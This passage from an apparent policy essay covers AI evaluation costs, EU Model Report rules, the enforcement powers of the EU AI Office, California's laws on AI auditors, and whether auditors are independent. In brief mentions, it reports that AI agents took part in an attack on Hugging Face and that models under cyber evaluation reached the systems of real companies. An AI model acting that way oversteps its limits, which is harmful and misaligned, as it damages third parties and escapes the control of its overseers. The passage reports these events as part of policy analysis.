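Even an honestly conducted test has limits, because it can't safely reproduce every real setting. CSIS gives classified networks and advanced laboratories as examples, and recommends that evaluators disclose these limits along with the scores.

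### What testing costs

Investigating even one incident can be expensive. METR's inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face used about $400,000 in computing credits, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

Expertise is harder to obtain. The Code suggests that evaluators have a doctorate or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, have developed a published or widely used test, or have worked in the field for three years. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology call for experts in subjects ranging from cybersecurity to mental health.

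Testing can also do harm directly. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* notes that in 2026, models under cyber evaluation reached the systems of real companies. An unnecessary cyber test therefore risks harm as well as wasting money.

The burden falls most heavily on small developers. A company with ten employees can't keep a virologist on staff, and Vanschoren warns that classifying too many models as risky could impose disproportionate costs on smaller firms. Shared testing facilities and free, easy-to-use benchmarks would help. CSIS wants Congress to fund secure cyber ranges and controlled biological facilities, which could give small developers a safe place to test models that a screen has flagged.

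The Code lets smaller companies give less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluations. Any provider may go ahead without an outside evaluator if it searches early for a qualified one and finds none, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is a sensible response to the shortage of evaluators, but it leaves the provider as the only judge of its own model.

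### Evidence that a reviewer can check

A reviewer needs to see how the developer reached its conclusion. The Code's rules for Model Reports are a useful guide, even for models that the Code doesn't cover. They require a provider to explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how it ran the tests and how it tried to draw out the model's abilities. The provider must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

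The report must contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Reading them is an easy and effective check. If a model scored 3% on a biology test, a few samples may show whether it gave wrong answers, which would support an exemption, or refused to answer or crashed, which would not.

The whole file for a narrow model could be a few pages long. The developer of a tool that removes noise from recordings would describe its inputs and outputs, and state that the exemption ends if anyone adds a language model. The developer of a protein model would add screening results and samples. Developers can give outsiders enough detail to audit the methods, as CSIS recommends, without publishing anything that would help someone misuse the model.

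### Europe's reviewer

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can impose fines, evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the EU market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its evaluation unit is small, with 36 people according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

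The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the office can then test the model itself, according to Mondaq. Uuk's (2026) *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

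These powers work well for checking a provider's claim that its large model is similar to one it has already assessed, because the AI Office receives the comparison and can demand the evidence behind it. They are much less useful for narrow models. A company that decides its model isn't general-purpose has no Model Report to send, so usually nobody reviews that decision.

### California's auditors

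In California, too, the developer mostly judges its own model. The state's frontier AI law doesn't require red-teaming or an independent audit and creates no dedicated regulator, as Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) points out. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and any outside evaluators' involvement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but it can comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved.

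California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for materially false statements about compliance (National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026)). But someone first has to discover that a statement is false, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that without outside verification the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases.

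If a state extended this penalty to false exemption claims and checked 5% of claims at random, a developer who lied would face an average fine of at most $50,000, a tenth of the hypothetical $500,000 cost of full testing. Lying would be cheaper than testing unless the state checked more than half of all claims, raised the fine or could take the model off the market.

Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 regulate AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may check AI systems for compliance with California law. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client company for the subject of the audit. Auditors can also seek a higher, voluntary status as state-approved "independent verification organizations". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent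 AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires a developer to get an audit, although having one may reduce the developer's legal liability.

In November the state's experts recommended that California go much further by setting baseline safety standards for all AI companies and requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the legislature applied the testing requirement to every model, a company with a speech transcriber would need an outside auditor, so lawmakers would have to decide which requirements a narrow model can skip. None of the recommendations was law by early December, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, but the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

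*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment think tank with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the basic approach of the existing law. It describes a division of labour in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. The reasoning is that companies hold much of the expertise and that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. The same division would suit exemptions, since a developer usually knows best what its model can do.

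So far, though, California relies more on trust than on verification. The study concludes that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. It also discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which is relevant because the study argues for letting companies design their own practices.

### Can an auditor be independent of its client?

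Evaluators usually depend on AI companies for access and often for money. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so they will be invited back (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). OpenAI gave METR free credits for its inquiry into OpenAI's own agents, and the model METR used came from the same family as those that took part in the attack.

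Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. California's experts suggest that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Assigning auditors would be particularly useful for exemptions, because a developer that could choose its auditor would look for the one most likely to agree that its model is narrow.

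Compulsory audits may be done with little effort. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to satisfy a law. Publishing the results would partly counter this, because other evaluators could then judge the quality of the work. The Code helps by barring providers from delaying outside evaluators' publications by more than 30 business days, except in special cases.

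### Government testers

Government testers have less reason to please a developer, and they can use classified information. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes mandatory vetting of frontier models by CAISI or private verification organisations. Evaluators would have to consult the intelligence community, because classified information could change whether they judge a model safe to release. For example, an outside biologist who doesn't know which step a foreign weapons programme has failed to solve might consider a protein model harmless.

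For now, American developers submit models to federal testers voluntarily, and a developer who thinks its model is too narrow to test has no reason to volunteer. CSIS suggests that agencies buying frontier systems require regular evaluations, and a new assessment whenever a model's performance changes materially. An agency buying a narrow model could likewise ask for an exemption file, so that a reviewer would see at least some exemption claims.
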